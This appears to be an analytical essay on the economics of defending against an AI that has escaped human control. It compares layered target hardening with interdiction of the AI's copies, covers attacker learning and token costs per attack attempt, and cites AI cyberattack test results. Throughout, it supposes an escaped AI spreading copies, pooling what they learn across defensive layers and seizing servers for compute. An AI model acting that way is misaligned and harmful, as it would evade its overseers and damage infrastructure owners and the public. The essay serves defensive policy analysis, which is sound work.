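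Atkinson and Kress (2023), in *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, give a reason to combine the two formulas this way. They treat each layer as a race in which the attacker tries to get through before the defender detects it. If both times are random with constant rates, the attacker's chance of getting through a layer is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the ratio form. The attacker has to get through every layer, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one.

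In Atkinson and Kress's main model, the attacker must also divide its resources among the layers. If the two sides are evenly matched, the attacker's chance of success is 1/2 with one layer and about 1 in 1,000 with ten, even if the defender's total budget stays the same. They also consider an attacker that can use the same people and tools at both layers. If that case is extended to ten layers, a defender who only spreads a fixed budget across them lowers the attacker's chance from 50% to 39%, and can never get it below about 37%, however many layers are added. An AI would presumably bring the same skills to every layer, so the defender would need more money for each one, as the table assumes.

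Economists have long known that the choice of formula matters. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) contrasted formulas in which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending with formulas in which it depends on the difference. The usual difference formula is a logistic curve, and on a well-defended target it behaves like layers, because each extra unit of spending divides the attacker's chance of success by about the same factor. It would be hard to tell from modest security budgets which formula is right, because the first $10,000 has the same effect in every column of the table. The columns differ only when the defender faces many attempts and tries to hold L very low.

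### Whether the bigger budget wins

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), a blog post about tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, makes a more practical case for the proportional price. Britain's AI Security Institute had several models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $12,500 for Mythos. Mythos completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and the models kept making progress as their budgets grew.

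The post concludes that a defender must spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. It compares this to proof of work, which some cryptocurrencies use to reward whoever does the most computation. To protect a single target, the defender would have to match the attacker's spending. To protect T targets that all run different code, it would have to spend that amount T times, because the attacker could aim its whole budget at any one of them.

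According to the post, companies that rely on the same open-source library can share the cost of searching it for vulnerabilities, though a widely used library is also worth more to an attacker. The post also predicts that the market value of an exploit will determine how much defenders must spend. That is plausible for criminals who sell exploits, but an AI that wants computing power or control may value access to a server at far more than its market price.

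The test supports only part of this argument. It measured how far models got through one simulated network, not how many flaws an attacker could still find after a defender had searched the same system with the same model. If a thorough search leaves almost no flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender can stop spending while the attacker keeps spending for no return.

The programmer antirez rejects the comparison with proof of work for a similar reason. Enough computation is guaranteed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle eventually, but repeated searches of the same code by the same model run out of new paths to explore. After that, the model's intelligence limits what it can find. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that occurs only when a missing check, an integer overflow and a wrongly reached branch combine. He reports that the weaker models he tried sometimes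 flagged the separate parts but never identified how those parts combine.

 

This is one person's test of one flaw. If he is right, a larger budget helps neither side beyond some point, which weakens the case for a proportional price. But a defender with a weaker model than the attacker's would then be unable to make up the difference with any amount of money.

### Failures that go through every layer

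Layers of defense may share a weakness. One stolen administrator's password may open the firewall, the file server and the backups, and a flaw in an operating system can disable every security program that runs on it. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a shared weakness and gets past every layer, however many there are. A million independent attempts then have about a 63% chance of causing at least one breach (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000).

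Suppose each layer otherwise fails one time in ten. Against a million attempts, the chance of a breach is about 86% with six layers, 67% with seven and 63% with twenty. If a defender will accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach, no amount of spending on layers alone is enough beyond about 1,000 attempts. That is worse for the defender than a cost that rises in proportion to attempts.

Atkinson and Kress study a milder case, in which the attacker may win outright after breaking only the outer layer. Their example is an employee who emails a secret file home and so leaves a copy on the mail server, outside the inner defences. When the two sides are evenly matched at both layers, a 20% chance that breaking the outer layer wins outright raises the attacker's overall chance from 25% to 30%. Even a perfect inner layer would leave the attacker a 10% chance. The defender's best response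 is to raise the outer layer's share of its budget from 50% to 60%.

A defender can also spend money on reducing the shared weakness. Separate administrator accounts, offline backups and products from different makers make it less likely that one failure gives an attacker access to everything. Cutting the chance of a complete bypass from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the 63% to about 0.1%. The layer formula doesn't include the cost of doing this, which could vary enormously between targets.

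The 63% figure also depends on each attempt having an independent chance of finding the bypass. That is reasonable for an administrator who falls for one forged message in a million, but not for a flaw that is either present or absent. If one target in a million has such a flaw, a million identical attempts on a single target have only a one-in-a-million chance of success, while one attempt on each of a million targets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the flaws arise independently. So for flaws of this kind, an attacker gains more from reaching many targets than from trying one target many times.

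### Attackers that learn from failure

In the blockade model, the attacker starts over with each attempt and must beat every layer at once. Lohn also models a patient intruder that works through the layers one at a time and remembers how it beat each one. In the extreme case, each layer stops the first attempt against it, but the attacker then knows how to beat it, so n layers fall after only 2n attempts.

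More generally, an attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it beats a layer for the first time. If the layer stays broken from then on, the total for n layers is

n × (1 − p)/p

If an attacker can learn to beat layers one at a time, fifteen layers that each take about 20 tries (p = 0.05) fall after about 285 attempts. If it had to beat all fifteen at once and learned nothing, it would need around 33 billion billion attempts on average. Learning removes nearly all the benefit of stacking layers because each layer then adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it. To make a learning attacker need a million attempts, the defender would have to buy more than 52,000 layers of this quality, so the price of defense is again proportional to the number of attempts it must withstand.

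Lohn replies that each attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If the defender detects 5% of attempts, an attacker has about a 1 in 2 million chance (0.95^285) of making all 285 unnoticed. A hundred thousand such attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of even one breach. Doubling the number of layers, the number of tries each layer takes or the detection rate would lower that combined chance to about 1 in 100 million.

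With detection, the number of layers needed is again logarithmic, at about (p/d) × ln(A/L), where d is now the chance of detecting an attempt and A is the number of attackers. But this result depends on Lohn's assumption that, after detecting an attacker, the defender removes it and repairs every layer it had broken, by resetting passwords, changing permissions and patching software. An attacker that comes back has to start again, and Lohn counts it as another attacker.

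Even this case for hardening relies on removing attackers, though only from the target's own systems. This form of resilience works without interdiction as long as detection and repair keep up with the attacks.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might listen in and find out which layers were broken. That makes sense for rival criminals, but copies of one AI have much less reason to keep secrets from each other. Sharing would matter most when repairs are slow. If a hundred copies tried the same layer at once, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one would beat it, and that copy could tell the others how. They could probably get through all fifteen layers in about fifteen rounds. The defender would detect roughly five copies in each round, but detecting them would help only if it could repair the broken layers before the last round.

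Quick repairs would make it much less useful for copies to share what they learn. Lohn points out that changing a password or patching a flaw in response to one attacker also stops any other attacker who had found the same way in. The model leaves out this benefit. The answer therefore depends on whether copies learn from one another and whether they do so faster than the defender can make repairs.

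### Defences that lose their value

Even a defence that works well at first may do less once attackers have studied it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The chance of a breach is

q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + g × d × s))

Here q₀ is the chance before either side invests, d is the defender's investment, and s is the amount of useful information (signal) the defender's detection tools receive. The attacker's investment raises h, the strength of its attacks, and lowers g, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. For a given attacker, the chance falls in proportion to 1/d when d is large, so the model starts from the less favourable kind of contest function.

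The fall in g is the adversarial discount. An attacker facing good detection invests in evasion, and one facing analysts who are good at sorting alerts floods them with more alerts. Each defense deployed gives the attacker more to undermine, so the defender's spending makes the attacker's next investment more rewarding. Defenders can attack their own systems to find flaws first, but Bono argues that this reduces the discount without eliminating it. An attacker can adapt immediately, while a defender must check that each change won't interrupt service or break other software.

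Bono compares the two sides with an arms race ratio, the effect of a little more attacking investment divided by the effect of a little more defensive investment. This ratio is the number of units the defender needs to cancel one unit of attack, so multiplying it by the relative price of those units gives the exchange ratio. In a simple case, g × s starts at 1, and the attacker's first units of investment raise h and lower g at a rate of 50% per unit. The ratio is then 0.5 + d. The defender has a two-to-one advantage before it invests anything, loses it after half a unit and is at a disadvantage of 2.5 to 1 after two units.

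Bono shows that the race settles at a single level of spending from any starting point, as long as the discount doesn't deepen too fast. The attacker never spends more than a breach is worth to it. If the discount is steep, though, both sides still spend heavily once the race settles. The ceiling on the attacker's investment also rises as AI gets cheaper, because the same prize then justifies more investment.

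A self-interested firm may stop spending long before it reaches a low L. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a firm's chance of a breach depends on its vulnerability and its own spending. Bono notes that the model caps worthwhile spending at 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. His own model reduces to Gordon–Loeb when the attacker doesn't respond, and more spending is worthwhile when the attacker does. A firm has no reason in either model to spend money on preventing the harm that an AI could do to others from the firm's servers.

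### When defensive effort is spread thin

Bono then divides what a defender protects into separate surfaces, such as its email, laptops and cloud accounts. If the defender has a fixed number of analysts, each new surface leaves less attention for the others. In the worst case, where no information passes between surfaces, the attention each one gets approaches zero as their number grows, and the defender's investment has almost no effect.

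The remedy is what Bono calls signal correlation, where a warning on one surface improves detection on the rest. Its strength γ runs from 0, when nothing carries over, to 1, when every surface benefits fully from the others' signals. With analysts' attention fixed and N surfaces, the arms race ratio before either side has invested is

R₀ = r × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where r is the ratio for a single surface. The table takes r as 0.1, a tenfold advantage for the defender.

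| Surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

With full correlation, the ratio doesn't depend on the number of surfaces. Even weak correlation caps the ratio, because for any γ above zero it can't exceed r/γ, which is 1 in the middle column. Automated detection, whose capacity grows with the number of surfaces, would help the defender further.

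However, the ratio only compares the next unit of investment on each side. In Bono's model, the total breach rate eventually grows in proportion to the number of surfaces, even with full correlation. A defender who wants to hold L constant therefore has to make each surface safer as the number of surfaces grows. Bono also takes γ as given and doesn't say what it would cost to raise it.

Correlation works better against some attacks than others. A complex attack that touches many surfaces leaves traces that a defender can connect, so strong correlation may push attackers towards simpler methods. Attackers with enough at stake would probably change tactics and keep going. If an attacker gets in through a compromised supplier, correlation can't stop the initial spread to the supplier's customers, but it can help those customers detect what the attacker does next.

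Sharing signals between organisations raises a different problem, because each one pays for its contribution while most of the benefit goes to others. Bono argues that firms will therefore share too little and spend too much on private defences that merely send attackers elsewhere. This is an economic argument that he doesn't derive from the model. The claim about private defences also assumes that attackers choose among targets. An AI with enough copies to attack every target would have no need to go elsewhere, so one firm's hardening would not increase the danger to its neighbours.

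### When one loss is total

The number of targets matters most when losing any one of them means losing everything. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, study a defender who must hold every sub-network and an attacker who needs only one. Both commit their forces at the same time, and whoever commits more to a target wins it. In equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one sub-network, chosen at random, so the defender has to guard them all. Suppose each sub-network is a single target, and keeping them all is worth 200 times as much to the defender as breaking one is to the attacker. With 100 targets, the formulas imply that the defender spends on average 50 times the attacker's prize, while the attacker spends on average a quarter of that prize and doesn't attack half the time. The defender's spending rises in proportion to the number of targets until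 there are 200. After that it falls, because the defender sometimes does better to leave everything undefended, which it does half the time with 400 targets. A sub-network that survives as long as any one of its five parts holds adds only a fifth as much exposure as a single target, so when there are too many single points of failure, this defender gains more from redundancy than from guarding each one more heavily.

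## The view that money is better spent on stopping the attacker

A defender who hardens has to pay at every target, including the many that nobody ever attacks. Spending on interdiction protects every target at once, because a copy that has been shut down can't attack a hospital, a pumping station or anything else. People who favour interdiction therefore expect it to become the cheaper option when there are enough targets. Their argument doesn't require interdiction to be cheap or to remove the attacker completely.

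### Protection that covers every target

Terrorism researchers use the term *overarching protection* for anything that protects many targets at once. Their usual examples are border security, intelligence and emergency response, so the category includes some resilience as well as interdiction.

For example, Powell in 2007 considered a setting with border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations as well as hardening. If such operations stop a third of all attacks, the expected loss falls by a third at every site, and the attacker's order of preference among the sites doesn't change. Hardening one site may instead send the attacker to another.

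The earlier example of three sites worth 10, 6 and 3 shows when a defender should switch from hardening sites to stopping the attacker. Against an attacker that strikes once, dividing the worst expected loss by e costs one unit of money while a single site has the highest expected loss, two units once two sites are tied and three once all three are. A border defence that divides the chance of any attack getting through by e for every 2.5 units spent is therefore worth buying only once all three sites are tied. Using it from that point brings the worst expected loss down to 2 for about 2.9 units in total, instead of 3.1 with hardening alone. The saving is small because there are only three sites. With a hundred sites tied, hardening would cost 100 units to achieve the same reduction as 2.5 units of border defence.

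Haphuriwat and Bier modeled this choice in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (2011). They observe that officials find it fairly easy to decide which targets to harden, but much harder to compare hardening with something as different as reducing the chance that weapons cross the border. Their model divides one budget between hardening and overarching protection, and covers natural disasters as well as attacks. When they applied it to critical assets in Wisconsin, the best division was in some cases substantially better than the historical one. The assets had similar risk scores, between 43 and 56, so an attacker would lose little by switching between them, and a defender relying on hardening would have to harden nearly all of them.

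Bier later returned to the question in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections* (Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, 2023). In this model, some protections cover a group of cities and others cover assets within one city. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every protection that covers its target. As the number of assets per city rose in the paper's experiments, the best budget shifted from hardening towards overarching protection, until the shares levelled off.

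In the model, the chance of breaching a protection is (α/(α + x))^κ, where x is the spending on it, α sets how much money it takes to have an effect and κ sets how strong the effect is. κ is 7 throughout. α is 0.01 for hardening one asset and 1 for a country-level protection, which therefore needs a hundred times as much money for the same effect. In a simplified case with equally valuable targets, one country-level protection that covers them all and a budget of 2 units, the defender should spend about 73% of the budget on hardening if there are 10 targets. The share falls to 50% with 100 targets, 25% with 200 and zero with 300 or more.

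The number of targets is only one of the decisive factors. Yolmeh and colleagues found that their results were particularly sensitive to the cost-efficiency of each option. When they reduced the cost-efficiency parameter α for city-level protection from 0.1 to 0.075, the shares of hardening and city-level protection changed differently as the number of cities grew. Defenders are often unsure of these values, so it is hard to tell which result applies to a real country.

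The case for stopping the attacker also depends on whether one breach is enough to cause disaster. *Combined Series and Parallel Systems Subject to Individual Versus Overarching Defense* (Hausken, 2013) compares systems that fail when any component fails with systems that survive as long as one component does. As components are added, spending shifts from individual to overarching protection in the first kind of system, and the other way in the second. A defender who wants to prevent every breach is in the first situation. One whose hospitals can cover for each other is closer to the second and has less reason to favour stopping the attacker.

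The defender doesn't have to choose only one. In another model, from Hausken's *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets* (2014), the attacker must win a contest over the overarching protection before it can attack any individual asset. As long as extra effort doesn't shift the odds too sharply, the defender prefers to have both kinds of protection, and the attacker prefers to face only one.

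### The number of targets that makes interdiction cheaper

Suppose, using invented prices, that $10,000 of hardening on a target divides an attempt's chance of success there by e, and that $50 million of interdiction divides the number of attempts by e. Either purchase then divides the expected number of breaches at that target by e.

With T targets, the hardening costs T × $10,000 and the interdiction costs $50 million. The two are equal when

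T = $50 million / $10,000 = 5,000

Hardening is the better purchase below 5,000 targets, and interdiction is better above that. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of attempts, M, which determines how much protection the defender needs in total. If an unhardened target falls to any attempt, the defender has to cut the expected number of breaches by a factor of about M/L, or ln(M/L) divisions by e, whichever method it uses. L is the permitted chance of any breach, which is one in a thousand in the table.

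| Targets | Hardening alone, 1 million attempts | Interdiction alone, 1 million attempts | Hardening alone, 1 billion attempts | Interdiction alone, 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $207 million | $1.04 billion | $276 million | $1.38 billion |
| 5,000 | $1.04 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.38 billion | $1.38 billion |
| 100,000 | $20.7 billion | $1.04 billion | $27.6 billion | $1.38 billion |

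A thousandfold increase in attempts raises every cost by a third and doesn't change any of the comparisons. Going from 1,000 targets to 100,000 makes hardening a hundred times as expensive but doesn't change the cost of stopping the attacker.

However, the interdiction columns implausibly assume that the price of interdiction stays constant. The first copies are probably much easier to find than the last, so the price should rise as the defender finds more of them. To meet the limit by interdiction alone, the defender would have to be 99.9% sure that the attacker never made an attempt.

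Suppose instead that each step of interdiction divides the number of attempts by e, and that the first step costs $50 million, the second $100 million, the third $150 million and so on. With 20,000 targets, hardening costs $200 million for each equivalent step. The first three steps of interdiction remove 95% of attempts for $300 million, while the same protection through hardening would cost $600 million. The fourth step costs the same either way, and after that hardening is cheaper. Interdiction therefore saves the defender $300 million, but that is only about 7% of the roughly $4.1 billion that hardening alone would cost against a million attempts, and most of the money still goes on hardening.

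Few real figures exist for the cost of either hardening targets or stopping attackers. Some are available for physical hardening in Wisconsin, where critical infrastructure grants often paid for fences, security cameras and lighting (Wisconsin Watch, 2011). Bier and Jamshidi (2010), in *Cost-effectiveness of Investments in Defense of Critical Infrastructure*, compared the state's risk scores for its sites before and after such spending, which ranged from nothing to $485,000 per site. They estimate that spending $100,000 on a site outside the transport sector with an initial score of 50 out of 100 reduces its score by about 13%.

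If every further $100,000 removed another 13% of the remaining risk, dividing the risk by e would cost about $720,000 per site. Spending $50 million on interdiction would then be the better purchase above about 70 sites, rather than 5,000. The estimate of 70 is very rough because the scores came from a risk-assessment tool, not from any record of attacks, and because sites that spent an extra $100,000 achieved 17% less risk reduction, all else equal. Bier and Jamshidi conclude only that the value of spending more varies widely from site to site, not that it does harm. Results for fences and cameras are also weak evidence about software, where hardening might cost far less.

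### Fewer targets and shared repairs

A defender can also avoid the threshold by protecting fewer things. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) recommended a paper arguing that protection makes sense only if it is feasible for a whole class of targets and losing one would have large consequences. For many other targets, the paper argues, protection is a waste of money.

Spending on stopping the attacker instead of hardening every target is good advice against a bomber, because destroying a minor target achieves little. It is riskier against an AI that can use a minor server to run another copy of itself. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) shows that, even when the attacker can strike only one location, a defender with a growing number of locations can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable locations stays bounded. That condition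 may fail if an AI values nearly every computer.

A shared repair has the opposite effect, because part of its cost, like the cost of interdiction, doesn't depend on the number of targets. Suppose a fix that divides an attack's chance of success by e on every target costs $5 million to develop and $500 per target to install. The total, $5 million + $500 × T, stays below the $50 million cost of interdiction until there are 90,000 targets, so the threshold rises from 5,000 to 90,000. If installation were free, the fix would be cheaper than interdiction for any number of targets.

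The saving disappears if the targets have too little in common. If they run ten different systems and each system needs its own $5 million fix, development alone costs $50 million. Interdiction is then always cheaper than the shared repairs, and the threshold returns to 5,000. Interdiction therefore looks best when a country has many different kinds of targets, such as old industrial equipment from dozens of manufacturers, and much weaker when most targets run a few products whose makers can update them automatically.

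### What partial success is worth

The threshold compares the price of one more improvement through each method. A government considering a particular operation also needs to know how much less hardening targets would need if the operation removed, say, 90% of attempts.

If each additional $10,000 spent on hardening a target divides an attempt's chance of success by e, the saving from stopping attempts is modest. Removing 90% of attempts has the same effect as making each attempt one-tenth as likely to succeed, which would cost $10,000 × ln 10, or about $23,000 per target. The saving is the same whether the attacker started with a thousand attempts or a billion. It totals about $115 million for 5,000 targets and about $2.3 billion for 100,000.

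When the cost of hardening is proportional to the number of attempts, removing 90% of attempts saves 90% of the cost. The next table compares the two extremes with the intermediate cases from the previous section, where the first $10,000 spent on a layer halves the attacker's chance of success. It assumes the defender accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of breach.

| How hardening works | Cost per target, 1,000 attempts | Cost per target, 100 attempts | Saving |
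|---|---|---|---|
| Each $10,000 divides the chance by e | $138,000 | $115,000 | $23,000 (17%) |
| Ten layers with diminishing returns | $298,000 | $216,000 | $82,000 (27%) |
| Two layers with diminishing returns | $20 million | $6.3 million | $13.7 million (68%) |
| One defence with diminishing returns | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion (90%) |

The faster the price of hardening grows with the number of attempts, the more even partial interdiction is worth. If the price grows logarithmically, as in Lohn's formula, interdiction is worth paying for mainly when there are many targets, but growth in proportion to the number of attempts justifies paying a great deal for it even to protect one target.

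Stopping attackers also helps in cases where adding layers fails. If one attempt in a million bypasses every layer, a defender facing 10,000 attempts can't meet the one-in-a-thousand limit however many layers it adds. Removing 95% of the attempts would leave 500, few enough to make the limit achievable again. In Lohn's whack-a-mole model, where the layers that different attackers break add up, removing 90 of 100 attackers reduces the number of layers needed from about a thousand to about a hundred.

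Stopping only some of the copies is worth much less if they all try the same things, because the defender could then eliminate 90% of them without becoming noticeably safer. The argument for spending on stopping the attacker therefore depends on the copies trying different things, as does the worry about how many copies there are.

All these savings also assume that the attempts stay removed. An attacker that soon replaces its lost copies makes the defender pay again.

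### Why governments would have to pay

Even where interdiction is cheaper than hardening, target owners are unlikely to pay for it. With 100,000 targets, $50 million of interdiction comes to $500 per target, a twentieth of the cost of equivalent hardening. But an owner acting alone would have to pay the full $50 million for interdiction, compared with $10,000 for its own defences. Each owner would also benefit from an operation that the others paid for, even without contributing.

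Trajtenberg (2004), in *Crafting Defense R&D Policy in the Anti-Terrorist Era*, made this argument about terrorism. Fighting terrorists at the source lowers the chance of any attack, which benefits everybody, so the government has to do it. An owner who protects a single target lowers the chance of an attack there but raises it for other targets. Trajtenberg's model implies that the government should spend enough at the source that private owners have no incentive to invest in their own security.

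That conclusion is too strong for an AI attacker. It depends partly on private protection diverting the attacker to other targets, which matters little if the AI is attacking every target anyway. One owner's hardening might help the others by keeping the AI from using that owner's server to attack them. The argument that interdiction needs public money still holds, because it depends only on everyone benefiting from interdiction.

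Trajtenberg also concluded that intelligence was the key part of fighting terrorism and should be the main purpose of defence research. But in 2001–2003, intelligence and anti-terrorism together received about 13% of the American defence research budget, while large weapons systems received about 30%. Some of the gap may come from secrecy, since the figures leave out the CIA's science directorate.

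### Acting before or after an escape

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should act on dangerous AI projects and the resources AI needs. They count losing control of an AI as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists.

The best-known proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they model on nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could covertly interfere with the model's training or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. The proposal also covers accidents, because a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers already face the threat of it.

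They also propose measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and requiring chips to report their location. Developers would protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. These measures might also help against an escaped AI, because a government that knows where the advanced chips are has a better idea of where many copies could be running.

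The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader case for prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what will come out, and asks what would happen if somebody drew a technology that let small groups cause mass destruction cheaply. Among billions of people, a few would probably use it. If no adequate defence existed, societies could survive only by catching those few before they acted. That would take preventive policing, meaning monitoring people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing such an attack, and in some cases much stronger global governance. Bostrom presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that such a technology will certainly appear.

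Most of these proposals would prevent a dangerous attacker from arising rather than stop one that is already running. Before an AI escapes, it runs in a data centre with an owner, an address and a power supply. Afterwards, its copies may be on machines whose owners don't know about them. Prevention can therefore focus on fewer places, but it has to act against projects that have done no harm and might never do any. Deterrence works only on the people who run a project, so the threat of sabotage may make a government more careful but can't stop copies that have already left its computers.

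Preventing an AI's escape and interdicting it afterward can be worth the same in the price formula. If the permitted chance of a breach, L, already allows for the possibility that no AI ever escapes, halving the chance of an escape has the same effect on the overall risk as halving the number of attempts after one. When protection multiplies, either saves about $6,900 per target. But a defender who saves that money through prevention will have weaker targets if an AI escapes anyway, and will face all of its attempts, whereas interdiction could still reduce their number.

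### The danger of the powers themselves

Interdiction could require governments to search computers, seize equipment and cut off services, sometimes before anyone has proved that an attack is under way. People could use those powers against political opponents or commercial rivals. An AI that took over the interdiction system could use it too, as Buterin warned in his argument for hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this danger, writing that a surveillance system run by AI might keep a totalitarian regime permanently in power.

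Sabotage between states could also lead to war. A government might mistake a rival's harmless project for a bid for dominance, or retaliate for an attack on its own data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce these risks by explaining in advance how they would escalate, giving rivals some view into their data centres and building those centres far from cities. These steps depend on cooperation between governments that distrust each other enough to threaten sabotage.

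How much power a government needs for interdiction depends a lot on where the attacker can run. If the AI needs large clusters of advanced chips, a government could watch a limited number of companies and order them to shut down particular machines. Courts could review those orders, and most people would never be watched. If copies can run on ordinary office computers, finding them all might require something much closer to Bostrom's preventive policing. Someone could consistently support the first kind of interdiction and oppose the second.

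A defender could try to include the risk of abuse in the cost of interdiction. If the risk doubled that cost from $50 million to $100 million for each division by e, the threshold would double from 5,000 targets to 10,000. But there is little evidence for estimating the risk, and the worst abuses may be impossible to undo. A country that overspends on firewalls can cut the budget the next year, but if it builds a system for watching every computer, the people who control it may refuse to give it up.

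## How many attempts AI copies can make, what they cost and whether they add up

All three views take the number of attempts, M, as given. But each copy of an AI that has escaped human control ties up computing power for as long as it works on a target. The AI's supply of computing power therefore limits M, and the amount each attempt uses largely determines the attempt's cost, a.

### Attempts per day

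A rough estimate multiplies the number of copies by how often each one can try:

attempts per day = (computing power available ÷ computing power per copy) × attempts per copy per day

Suppose an AI has enough chips to run 1,000 copies, and each copy uses 50 million tokens a day. If an attempt takes 100 million tokens, each copy finishes one every two days, and together they make 500 attempts a day. If an attempt takes 5 million tokens, they make 10,000 a day.

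The number of copies and their speed are invented, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published evidence on how many tokens a task takes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Tasks that would take a human a minute took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions.

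The table uses five thousand, five million and five billion to stand for these orders of magnitude. It also includes the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for its 20-hour simulated attack. The price of $125 per million tokens comes from the earlier figure of $12,500 for one such attempt by Mythos.

| Human time for the same work | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Attempts per day by 1,000 copies |
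|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | 5,000 | $0.63 | 10 million |
| An hour | 5 million | $625 | 10,000 |
| 20 hours | 100 million | $12,500 | 500 |
| A week | 5 billion | $625,000 | 10 |

These figures are very rough. AISI fitted a curve in which the number of tokens rises with human time to a power of about 0.7 to 1, which would make an hour's work at most 60 times as expensive as a minute's, not a thousand times. Developers also tend to charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so an attempt that is mostly reading would cost less than the table shows. An AI with its own chips also wouldn't have to pay a developer's profit margin.

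Still, the spread is so wide that someone who expects millions of attempts a day and someone who expects hundreds could both be right, about different kinds of attempt. The exchange ratio varies just as widely. In the earlier example, offsetting a doubling of attempts cost the defender about $8,200 per target. At $10 an attempt, the ratio turned in the defender's favour at 820 attempts per target. At 63 cents an attempt, it would do so at about 13,000. At $12,500 an attempt, even going from one attempt per target to two would cost the attacker more than it would cost the defender to offset the increase.

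Mythos costs $12,500 to do work that would take a human 20 hours, or about $625 per human hour replaced. That isn't obviously cheaper than hiring a skilled human. The advantage of AI at this price is mostly that an attacker can start a thousand copies in an afternoon.

### Stolen computing power

If the AI runs on computers it has taken over, somebody else pays for them. The attacker's cost, a, is then close to zero, so an exchange ratio in dollars would look terrible for the defender. But the AI still can't make more attempts than the stolen machines allow, and every attempt uses computing power that it could have used on another target.

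Criminals have been able to buy a thousand hijacked computers located in developed countries for $100 to $180. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher who studies the economics of cybercrime, cites that price in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, drawing on research published in 2011. The machines were ordinary computers that could send spam. Few of them could have run a large AI model, so the price is little help in judging what an AI would have to do to get useful chips.

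An AI's supply of stolen computing power grows only if a successful attack brings in more than the AI used to achieve it. Suppose an attempt takes 100 million tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, so that each success takes about 333 million tokens on average, counting failed attempts. If the captured network can run one copy at 50 million tokens a day, the AI has to hold it for nearly seven days to recover the tokens it used. If hardening lowers the chance of success to 3%, that rises to about 67 days.

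Hardening and quick removal can both slow the growth of M. The price of hardening leaves out this benefit because it treats M as fixed. The calculation also favors the attacker by assuming that the network has suitable chips and that the AI can install a copy on them.

### Why many weak targets escaped attack

Nearly two billion people used the internet when Herley wrote *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Many neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to suffer an attack each year. Herley attributes this to the costs that attackers also face.

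Herley divides attacks into two kinds by how their costs grow with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as a phishing email or a virus, costs very little more when the attacker doubles the number of victims. A non-scalable attack needs work on each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to their number. Scalable attacks can reach everybody, but they are highly visible and fall into only a few types. Non-scalable attacks can be far more effective against one person, but there were never enough attackers to use them on everyone. Herley points out that even if there had been two million attackers, users would have outnumbered them by a thousand to one.

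An attacker who wants money also needs the average gain per attack, including failed attacks, to exceed the average cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This may work occasionally, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

AI might change that result. If an agent can find a dog's name with a minute's worth of work, finding a million names would cost about $630,000 at the price in the table. If each account that opened yielded $1,000, the attacker would break even when one customer in 1,600 had used the dog's name and nothing else stopped the attacker. A hired human might do the minute's work for a similar price, but one person working full time would need about eight years to find a million names.

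Attackers can avoid attacking everyone if they can tell which targets are worth attacking, but Herley shows that this gets much harder when good targets are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. It then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000, and a sign that is five times as common is enough. Once attempts are 500 times cheaper, it doesn't need a sign, because attacking everyone pays for itself.

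Weak targets therefore lose their protection gradually as a falls, and eventually lose it entirely. Herley likewise says that if attacks cost nothing, or the prize were infinite, a defender could not safely neglect any defence. But he argues that real costs never fall that far, since otherwise attackers would hit every target continuously and spam would crowd out everything else on the internet.

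The limit Herley describes may not apply to an escaped AI. For criminals, most of the difficulty is in turning access into money. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, for example, so a thief with a stolen password also needs an accomplice to move the money somewhere the bank can't reach. But an AI that needs a server to run on can use one as soon as it controls it. Herley analyzes only attackers who want money and leaves open which targets would be most at risk from others.

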